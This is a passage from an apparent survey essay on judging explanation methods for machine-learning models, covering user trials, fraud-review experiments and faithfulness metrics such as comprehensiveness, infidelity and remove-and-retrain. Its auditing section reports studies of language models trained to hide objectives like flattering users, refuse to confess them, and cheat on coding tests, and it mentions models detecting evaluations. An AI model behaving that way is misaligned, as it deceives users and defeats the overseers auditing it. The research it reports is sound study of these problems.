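| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Attribution: most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Attribution: most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

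Three of the rows come from one attribution method, MExGen, which beat the models' own justifications when it pointed to a sentence but was useless when it pointed to a word. A trial of only one of these displays would have given a misleading impression of the method.

Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning raised correct predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage. For example, one question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Given reasoning that included this mismatch, the predictor stopped guessing a date and correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The same information would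 help in predicting any competent model's answer.

Other results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' self-explanations improved predictions across seven domains, and that the models had some advantage in explaining their own behaviour. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether a written narrative added anything to SHAP values for a forecasting model. Predictions were right 57.9% of the time with the narrative and 53.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the wrong predictions were made with high confidence.

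People rarely need to guess a model's output at work, because they can usually run the model. Buçinca and colleagues found in an experiment that how well explanations helped people predict a model's output did not show whether they would help people with a real task.

### Decisions by fraud analysts

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested explanations on a real fraud-review task. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed past transactions to which an online retailer's model had given intermediate risk scores. They could approve a transaction, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. Each condition covered 500 transactions.

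The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. Approving a fraudulent order for 100 dollars counted as a loss of 300 dollars, since it could attract more fraud and penalties. Rejecting an honest order of the same size counted as a loss of 80 dollars.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
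|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Data and the model's risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for models built from decision trees, and TreeInterpreter is another attribution method for such models. Neither of these methods nor LIME significantly changed losses or accuracy compared with the score alone. Taken together, the three methods slowed the analysts down. Explanations that listed random features did about as well as the real ones.

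The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with real explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. If Amarasinghe and colleagues had asked the analysts only how confident they felt, LIME would have looked like the best method.

The score-only condition was essential. In an earlier study, five anaesthetists were better at spotting the risk of low blood oxygen when they had a model's predictions with SHAP explanations. Nobody in that study saw the predictions alone, so the improvement may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

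Details of the task matter just as much. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), by Jesus and colleagues, used the same analysts and the same retailer but reached a different conclusion. The model's score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. Half of the transactions in that trial were fraudulent, compared with a true rate of 15%. The analysts could not pass on doubtful cases, and the researchers counted all errors equally.

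The later trial is more realistic, but a sample of three people is very small, and failing to find a significant difference does not prove that the methods are equally good. The analysts also worked through the explanation conditions in sequence, with the random and irrelevant features last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had learned to ignore explanations.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

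Auditing is a harder test of interpretability tools. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Four teams are too few to separate the value of the tools from the skill of the people using them, and the same teams cannot repeat the search once they know the answer.

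Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing it. The agent, run on the model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct.

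With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a second language model write many varied prompts for the target, and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity were less effective, and how much they helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. On the easiest group of targets, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets trained more strongly against confession, success was slightly lower with these tools than with conversation alone. A tool meant to make targets more honest cut success to 22.3% overall, partly because the targets admitted to faults they did not have.

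A tool that examines a model's internals may get credit for information the model would have revealed if questioned. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built a test to separate what the tool adds from what the model would say anyway. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, for instance whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a confident but false explanation, and some to give none. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on 90 other cases.

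They also proved a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Write $A$ for the best accuracy that any investigator could achieve on new cases using only $D$ and $V$, and $A_W$ for the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

$$A \;\le\; A_W \;\le\; A + \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}} .$$

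The term $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ do. If the tool only repeats the model's statements, $I$ is zero and the tool cannot improve the best achievable accuracy, however accurate its output is. The table shows the accuracy the investigator actually achieved.

| Added to the ten decisions | Models with true explanations | Models with no explanation | Models with false explanations |
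|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its answers were truthful. Otherwise, the best tool was relevance patching, a gradient-based method. The plain gradient also helped a little, although it fails one of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues consider essential. Most margins of error are about two points either way, so the small differences mean little. But the trial did compare self-explanations, attributions and circuits on one scale, which should be possible if the pragmatic view is right.

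The scale still depends on the purpose. For models with no explanation, relevance patching raised accuracy by 4.7 points and the score for naming the facts in the hidden rule by 16.8 points. It is therefore much more useful to an auditor who wants to know which facts matter than to one who wants to predict decisions.

In these trials researchers put the behaviour into the model themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied odd behaviour that arose naturally. For example, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a small computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

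They collected many such edits and asked a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, whether each would change the behaviour. In the comparison condition, it saw only the conversation transcript. In the other conditions, it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions, even after another model had spent a night looking for better ways to use them. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

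All three tools had helped in earlier auditing trials. Karvonen and colleagues think they helped because an implanted behaviour often shows up inside the model as a concept that is not in the prompt. In natural cases the cause is usually in the prompt, and the hard part is recognising it as the cause. One tool mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour in most cases, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

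One might reply that such tools are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This finding makes the reply less convincing, but four cases are too few to dismiss it.

### Useful explanations and true ones

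These trials also show that an explanation can help people without being true of the model. Llama's reasoning made Mistral and Qwen easier to predict, even though it did not describe how either worked. The random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would help in much the same way. False explanations can also create unwarranted trust in a model. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations led people to trust a biased model.

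True information can also be useless to whoever receives it. One AuditBench model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of such problems, which was a good clue, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The tool and the agent failed together, since a better investigator might have succeeded with the same clue.

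The opposite can happen too. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in ordinary language. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A trial with only one kind of predictor would have shown only the benefit or only the harm.

A pragmatist could answer that people will eventually find out an explanation is false if they use it for enough different tasks. Pando supports this answer, because the false explanations that some of its models gave did not help predict new decisions. The answer works less well where nobody can check the outcome. Karvonen and colleagues point out that interpretability tools are most valuable in those cases, such as finding out whether a model behaved well because it had detected a test without revealing this in its output.

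Researchers then have to rely on success at tasks they can check. This is reasonable only if the tool detects the same kind of fact in those tasks as in the ones they can't check. That is a claim about faithfulness, which usefulness was supposed to replace. The contrast between implanted and natural behaviours shows that a tool that succeeds at one task may fail at another, even when researchers can check both. Freiesleben and König also require faithfulness, because they want explanations to give the actual reasons for a decision so that people can decide for themselves whether to trust the model.

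### Who chooses the task

The choice of task can be as contentious as the choice of method. In the fraud trial, LIME had the highest accuracy of all seven conditions and also the largest loss of revenue. These differences may be due to chance, but they show how a method can rank first on one reasonable measure and last on another, even when both measure the same decisions. The retailer cares more about revenue, while a customer whose honest order was refused might care more about how often the analysts reject such orders.

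A bank might likewise want explanations that persuade rejected applicants to accept its decision, while the applicants want grounds for an appeal. Each side could run a careful trial and conclude that a different method is best. Freiesleben and König would reject explanations that serve a morally questionable purpose, even if they serve it well. That judgement requires an ethical argument, which a trial cannot supply. But the bank and the applicants can have that argument without first agreeing on whether explanations exist.

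## Whether faithfulness metrics are neutral between methods

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues showed that researchers test explanations with formulas far more often than with people. A faithfulness metric scores an explanation by changing an input and recording the model's output, which requires no participants or agreed task. It therefore looks like a common scale for methods with different assumptions. We can check this on the fire alarm, because we know its whole formula and can calculate every score exactly.

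### What the metrics compute

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set three widely used metrics side by side. Two of them look only at the set $R$ of features that an explanation picks out, usually those with the highest attributions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when those features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain:

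$$\text{COMP} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{SUFF} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with only } R).$$

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the model's prediction depends on the selected features, and a low sufficiency score, because those features alone are enough to produce the prediction.

Infidelity uses the attributions $\phi$ themselves. It subtracts a perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the change that the attributions predict with the change that occurs:

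$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\right].$$

Lower infidelity is better. Faithfulness correlation, a related but less strict metric, removes many sets of features of the same size and measures the correlation between the drop in output and the total attribution of each set.

Deletion and insertion curves test the whole ranking of features. Deletion removes features one after another, starting with the highest ranked, and plots the model's output. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly, so the area under it should be small. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking should give a large area.

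### Scoring the fire alarm

At the all-on input, occlusion gives the alarm's three sensors (0, 0, 0.3) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). The table scores both explanations with all-off as the baseline. For the two curves, the score is the mean output over the four stages. The smoke detectors tie in both explanations, and the scores are the same whichever way the tie is broken.

| Metric | Occlusion | Shapley values | Better score |
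|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 0.3 | 0 | Occlusion |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | 0.3 | 1.0 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, top feature | 1.0 | 0.3 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, top two | 0 | 0.3 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0.167 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, removing everything | 1 | 0 | Shapley |
| Faithfulness correlation, single features | 1 | −1 | Occlusion |
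| Faithfulness correlation, pairs | −1 | 1 | Shapley |
| Deletion curve | 0.825 | 0.725 | Shapley |
| Insertion curve | 0.725 | 0.825 | Shapley |

Faithfulness correlation goes from 1 to −1 when the metric removes two features at a time instead of one, even though the alarm and the explanations stay the same. Occlusion scores each feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is removed, so no method can score better on infidelity or correlation when the metric also removes one feature at a time. The Shapley values add up to 1.3, which is exactly the drop when all the features are removed. A method scores well when the metric makes the same comparison as the method.

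No method could come first on every row, because no ranking is best for both versions of comprehensiveness. The best single sensor to remove is the heat sensor, but the best pair is the two smoke detectors, and a ranking that puts the heat sensor first cannot also have the smoke detectors as its top two.

Infidelity has much the same form as the approximation problem of Han and colleagues, with the attributions as the weights of a linear model and the perturbations as its neighbourhood. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best. It can even favour a false explanation. The attributions (0, 0, −0.3) imply that the heat sensor lowers the score, which it does not, yet their infidelity under single removals is 0.12, better than the 0.167 for Shapley values.

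The ranking also depends on the baseline. Suppose the metric, but not the methods, uses a baseline in which the first smoke detector is already on. "Removing" that detector now does nothing, and the mean height of the deletion curve becomes 1.075 for occlusion and 1.225 for Shapley values, so occlusion now scores better. If the Shapley values are recomputed with the new baseline, they become (0, 0, 0.3) and the difference disappears. They had scored worse because their definition of absence differed from the metric's.

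### How baselines change the ranking

The same thing happens with real networks. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using one network and changing only what replaced the deleted pixels. The replacements included noise, a single colour, a local average and an image with some of its frequencies removed. The methods' deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement.

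They also show that the problem occurs even in linear models, so it does not depend on the complexity of neural networks. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (10, 1), setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 10 for $x_1$ and by 3 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ should rank first. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$ on average, so $x_2$ has the larger effect. Picard and colleagues prove that with a zero baseline, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE (which averages over many random masks) get the best deletion scores. With uniform noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad get the best scores. Han and colleagues saw the same split between methods when they perturbed the features of their life-expectancy model.

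Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 baselines, but the explanation Picard and colleagues found does not make insertion the better metric. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of baseline, which is unlike the images the network was trained on, and about 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still far from normal. Insertion therefore favours methods that most quickly make the image resemble the training images. Deletion accumulates 80% of its score on images that are still fairly normal.

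A good baseline should remove information without making the image strange. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and with most of them, the network still confidently assigned a class to an image made up only of the baseline. Picard and colleagues instead optimise an image until the network's last internal layer is close to zero, which improves the compromise. This reduces one source of error, but evaluators must still choose which features to remove together. The alarm's metrics disagree even though each sensor has a clear "off" state.

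### What large comparisons have found

In an early study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) treated metrics like psychological tests, which are of little use if different examiners get different results. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and produced heat maps with four attribution methods and an edge detector. They scored the maps by deleting pixels in order of importance, in reverse order and one at a time, replacing the deleted pixels with either an average colour or random colours.

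To test consistency, they treated each photograph as an examiner and measured whether photographs ranked the methods in the same order:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so $\alpha$ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. They also checked whether different metrics gave high scores to the same maps. They concluded that the metrics could be unreliable, depended on implementation details and did not all measure the same notion of faithfulness. Inconsistency between photographs is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks, since one method might be better on some photographs and worse on others. Inconsistency between metrics on the same map is stronger evidence, but it can occur without any measurement error, as in the alarm example.

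In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale with the LATEC benchmark. They applied 17 methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, to photographs, medical scans and 3D point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset.

On photographs, a variant of LRP for transformers ranked first among the 17 methods on three faithfulness metrics but 16th on faithfulness correlation. Raw attention weights ranked first on infidelity and 15th on faithfulness correlation, although both metrics test whether attributions match changes in the output. Klein and colleagues then checked how often the metrics agreed about a method significantly more than random rankings would. The metrics met this standard in a large majority of cases for three methods related to SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for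 occlusion, gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and a relative of Grad-CAM.

Some results were consistent across metrics. LIME never ranked above ninth for faithfulness on photographs, although it narrowly had the best average rank on point clouds. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting the average rank and its spread. The spread is useful because it shows how much the metrics disagree. The average is harder to interpret because it depends on how many metrics of each kind an evaluator includes. Adding five more single-removal metrics to the alarm's table would put occlusion ahead without revealing anything new about it.

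In *DocXEval*, a more recent benchmark, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on four models that read scanned documents, using 17 metrics and eight datasets. Five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and a deletion metric, ranked the methods in similar orders, with occlusion as the most faithful.

Two metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, did not correlate with the others at all. Monotonicity is 1 only if the output changes in one direction throughout, and slight noise made it 0 nearly every time. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to every method except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues reasonably judged both metrics unsuitable for their setting.

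The agreement among the other metrics is less independent than it seems. All the metrics that remove features, except infidelity, which added noise directly, used the same feature groups and baselines as the attribution methods. Occlusion also works by replacing features with those baselines. This shared design probably helped occlusion, but it can't fully explain the results, since raw attention uses no baseline and also did well on faithfulness.

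Saifullah and colleagues' choice of baselines also conflicts with Picard and colleagues' advice. They replaced random parts of each document and kept the baseline that hurt the model's performance least, reasoning that a larger loss probably meant the input had become strange. But a baseline might also do little harm because it removes little information. The trade-off Picard and colleagues found in images suggests this is a real risk.

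### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

A metric can avoid removing features by treating the explanation as a prediction of the model's behaviour. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned each explanation into a curve for every feature, added the curves and measured how well the sum reproduced the model's outputs on new data. They fitted only a constant, so that fitting could not make up for a poor explanation.

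The comparison covered four methods on 13 real datasets. Each method's score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the sum of curves reproduces.

| Method | Curves added as they are | Curves rescaled to fit the model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Accumulated local effects are related to partial dependence but avoid unrealistic combinations of features. Rescaling, which multiplies each curve by one fitted number, removes most of SHAP's lead, because LIME's curves were largely right in shape but wrong in scale. The methods therefore differ much less in the shape of their curves than in their exact values.

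The ranking also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence gives the best possible sum of single-feature curves when the features are independent. SHAP did worse than partial dependence on all five artificial datasets with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are related, SHAP did better on 12 of 13 and led by 0.096.

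For a similar calculation with the alarm, suppose that all eight states are equally common and that we read each attribution as the effect of switching a sensor on. With a suitable constant added, (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) accounts for 70% of the variation in the score and (0, 0, 0.3) accounts for 11%. But if the first smoke detector is always on, (0, 0, 0.3) accounts for all of it. This test concerns behaviour across a whole dataset, so it is of little use to an inspector who wants to know about one state.

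Selbæk and Hammer also tested the metrics by damaging explanations, either adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values. They then checked how often each metric gave the undamaged version the better score, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Metric | Correct on average | Correct for shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's $R^2$ | 96.7% | 99.5% |
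| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated the attributions are. They were not meant to test faithfulness, which is a good reason not to average them with metrics that were.

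Infidelity's failure is more surprising. Selbæk and Hammer point out that shuffling preserves the sizes of the attributions, and they conclude that infidelity mostly tests size. Another likely cause is that the metric doesn't suit the methods. Selbæk and Hammer used small random perturbations, for which the attributions with the lowest infidelity are close to the model's slopes. SHAP values can differ greatly from slopes, so even an undamaged SHAP explanation may score poorly on this version of infidelity. In that case, the result is stronger evidence against this pairing of metric and method than against infidelity in general.

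Such tests can identify a metric that doesn't detect obvious damage, but they give no basis for choosing between the metrics that pass. Faithfulness correlation did best here, but on the alarm it scored either occlusion or Shapley values higher, depending on how many sensors it removed.

### Retraining after removing features

When a model's output falls after pixels disappear, the model may have lost useful information or may simply be reacting to a strange image. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Hooker and colleagues, proposed to separate the two by retraining. The procedure, known as ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

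1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 50%, in all of them.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Images with missing pixels appeared throughout the new model's training, so they no longer differ from its training data. If its accuracy is still low, the missing pixels must have contained information needed for the task. On artificial data with known informative features, accuracy stayed level until the procedure began to remove those features, as expected.

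Retraining solves the problem of strange images, but it does so by changing the model. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features more than how well it explains the original model. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a measurement, and a model uses only the first. Deleting the first copy ruins this model's predictions, but a new model can use the second and do just as well. A correct explanation of the original model would then get a poor ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues recognised that with fully redundant features, accuracy might not fall until all of them were removed.

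Neighbouring pixels are often nearly redundant, so faithfulness metrics favour explanations that mark whole patches. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported an early sign of this. On CIFAR-10, two methods with smooth heat maps slightly outscored the paper's own method, and blurring that method's maps brought its score level with theirs.

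Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, made the objection precise. Let $A$ be an explanation, and let $\tilde{A}$ be the result of altering it by a rule that has no access to the model or the data. Write $Z$ for the model together with the explanation method. The alteration cannot add information about them:

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X).$$

A metric of how much an explanation reveals about the model should therefore not improve because of such an alteration. Song and colleagues give a simple case where ROAR does improve. Two features are independent coin tosses, and the correct label equals the first. Depending on the model, the explanation marks either the first or the second feature as more important, each with probability one half. After ROAR removes the marked feature, new models can reach 75% accuracy on average. If the explanation is changed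 to mark the first feature for every model, it no longer reveals anything about the model, but accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

They then blurred the heat maps from several methods on three image datasets. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and it improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions. Some of the improvements were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive. They also tested two "explanations" that ignored the model completely. Removing a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds left a retrained model with 71% accuracy, compared with 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same size.

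A defender of ROAR could correctly reply that removing a rectangle destroys more information about the bird, and that ROAR measured this. But the reply concedes the objection, because it means ROAR compares which sets of pixels a new model needs. A researcher studying the dataset may want that comparison, but it is not a neutral test of why the original model gave its answer.

### Randomising the model

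In the other, more modest attempt at neutrality, researchers replace a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recompute the explanation. An explanation of what the network learned should change, because the random network has learned nothing. In a related check, they train the network on random labels. Picard and colleagues recount that the original checks exposed methods whose heat maps depended on the input image and not on the model.

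This check needs no baseline and no definition of importance. It can detect a method that amounts to an edge detector, whose output, Tomsett and colleagues note, can resemble a genuine heat map. It would also detect the fixed explanation that beat the original one in the ROAR example, since that explanation stays the same whatever the model does. The same explanation can therefore do well on one supposedly neutral test and fail the other.

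A method can pass this check and still be wrong, because its explanations can depend on the weights in the wrong way. The check also cannot rank the methods that pass. If someone replaced all the numbers in the alarm's formula with random ones, both occlusion and Shapley values would almost certainly change, so both would pass.

A method that fails the check is not always at fault either. Cutting both smoke detectors out of the alarm leaves $f(x) = 0.3\,x_3$ and changes the Shapley values from (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) to (0, 0, 0.3), but occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.3) before and after. A researcher who expected every explanation to change would count this against occlusion, although it gives the correct effect of removing each input alone in both models. Similarly, gradient-times-input gives a black pixel zero whatever the weights are, so part of an image's outline may remain in the explanation after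 randomisation. How much an explanation should change depends on what a correct explanation of the altered model would look like, which is the question the check was meant to avoid.

If a method's explanations don't depend on the model at all, that is still strong evidence against a method meant to explain the model. The checks are also less common outside deep learning. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) left the checks out of their benchmark because they considered them more useful for deep networks.

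### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" is one idea with some of its details missing, rather than several unrelated ideas, as conflicts between even the best metrics might suggest.

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, one metric ranks explanation $e$ above $e'$ and the other ranks $e'$ above $e$. In the alarm example, occlusion and Shapley values provide such a pair of explanations. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict in this way, using one model with four on/off features and three explanations, where each metric ranks a different explanation highest. Switching a feature on never lowers this model's output, so the conflict doesn't require strange behaviour.

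They then write the metrics in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\bigl[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\bigr].$$

The score $s$ is the model's support for the output in question. The specification $\Sigma$ has three parts. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, the assessment $\ell$ determines what counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. For infidelity, $\nu$ is given by the chosen perturbations, $\ell$ is the negative squared prediction error, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the mean. The two infidelity rows in the alarm's table differ only in $\nu$.

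Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form.

| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen perturbations | Attributions predict the change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size replaced | Larger total attributions go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | A large drop | Mean |
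| Area over the perturbation curve | Top features disturbed in growing numbers | A large drop | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to top features | A large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | A small drop | Mean |
| Insertion | Top features restored in growing numbers | A high output | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | A small change | Mean |

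Each rewritten metric must rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does, and it may not use the model to choose convenient comparisons. Under these rules, comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve have the same assessment and aggregation and differ only in their altered inputs.

Metrics could disagree for three reasons. Researchers may have different concepts of faithfulness. For example, one may require an explanation to match the network's internal computation, while another requires it to match only the network's outputs. Researchers may also share a concept but specify it differently. Or they may agree on the exact quantity but make different errors in measuring it, as when two programs estimate the same average from different random samples.

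Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason best explains the conflicts among these eight metrics. All eight share a standard of accuracy, since they are all calculated from the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Measurement error cannot explain the conflicts, because the metrics measure different quantities and would conflict even if computed perfectly. The exact scores for the alarm support this. More samples would bring two estimates of the same infidelity closer together, but would never reconcile the results of removing single inputs with the result of removing all of them.

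They also argue, without relying on the formula, that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and that a list of features or numbers does not specify one. Highlighting both smoke detectors could mean that the score depends on them or that they would be enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. Requiring an explanation to be faithful does not settle which claim it makes, because that depends on how people use the explanation.

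This second argument is more persuasive. The success of the common form is weaker evidence because Shanklin and colleagues chose metrics that observe a fixed model's outputs, excluding ROAR because it changes the model, and their rules require every assessment to use those outputs. Unsurprisingly, the metrics then share a standard based on outputs. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether some choices, such as the baseline, belong to the specification or to the measurement.

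The three causes can occur together. The monotonicity score in DocXEval was nearly always zero, so it would be uninformative for any purpose. Deletion rankings may change with the baseline because the baselines test different questions, because deletion produces strange images, or both. Researchers still need to rule out poor measurement before attributing a conflict to a difference in specification.

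### What remains of incommensurability

If Shanklin and colleagues are right, conflicts between these metrics are weak evidence that methods from different paradigms lack a common measure. Researchers can state all eight metrics in one notation, identify where any two differ and calculate the consequences. Once they fix a specification, they can score any list of attributions, regardless of how the method's inventor defined an explanation.

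Mattioli and colleagues' paradigms also do not predict which method wins. Integrated Gradients belongs to a different paradigm from Shapley values but gets the same score on every metric in the alarm table. LIME shares a paradigm with Shapley values, but with a narrow neighbourhood it wins and loses on the same rows as occlusion.

Kuhn's own account fits better. In it, rival camps share standards that are too imprecise to settle every dispute, and faithfulness seems to be such a standard. Researchers can agree that an explanation should be accurate about the model and still need reasons from outside mathematics to decide which claim it should be accurate about. Shanklin and colleagues look for those reasons in the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They apply this approach to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants.

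Their conclusion covers only attributions and rationales, the sets of features that an explanation selects as important. They suggest that a similar analysis might extend to counterfactuals but have not carried it out.

The real obstacle for explanations of a network's internal workings may be that researchers mean different things by faithfulness. If two networks gave the same output on every input, any attribution would get the same score for both on all eight metrics, even if the networks computed those outputs in different ways. A researcher in mechanistic interpretability could fairly object that none of the eight measures what they mean by faithfulness. Choosing a different baseline or aggregation would not answer that objection, because the metrics would still depend only on the outputs.

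## Whether agreement between methods is evidence that they are right

Faithfulness metrics can rank explanation methods only after someone has chosen which inputs to compare. Some researchers therefore compare the explanations themselves and trust a result more if several methods produce it. Schuster and Boge defend this idea in *How can we trust opaque systems?* They borrow it from the philosophy of science, where the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Scientific models all contain false assumptions, but if models with different false assumptions give the same result, those assumptions probably did not produce it.

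The strength of agreement as evidence depends heavily on whether the methods' mistakes are independent. Suppose two methods are used to find which of three features would lower a model's output most if removed. Each is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two features at random. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right 36% of the time and make the same mistake 8% of the time, so a shared answer is right about 82% of the time (0.36/0.44). But if the second method is a copy of the first, they always agree, and a shared answer is still right only 60% of the time.

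### Two kinds of robustness

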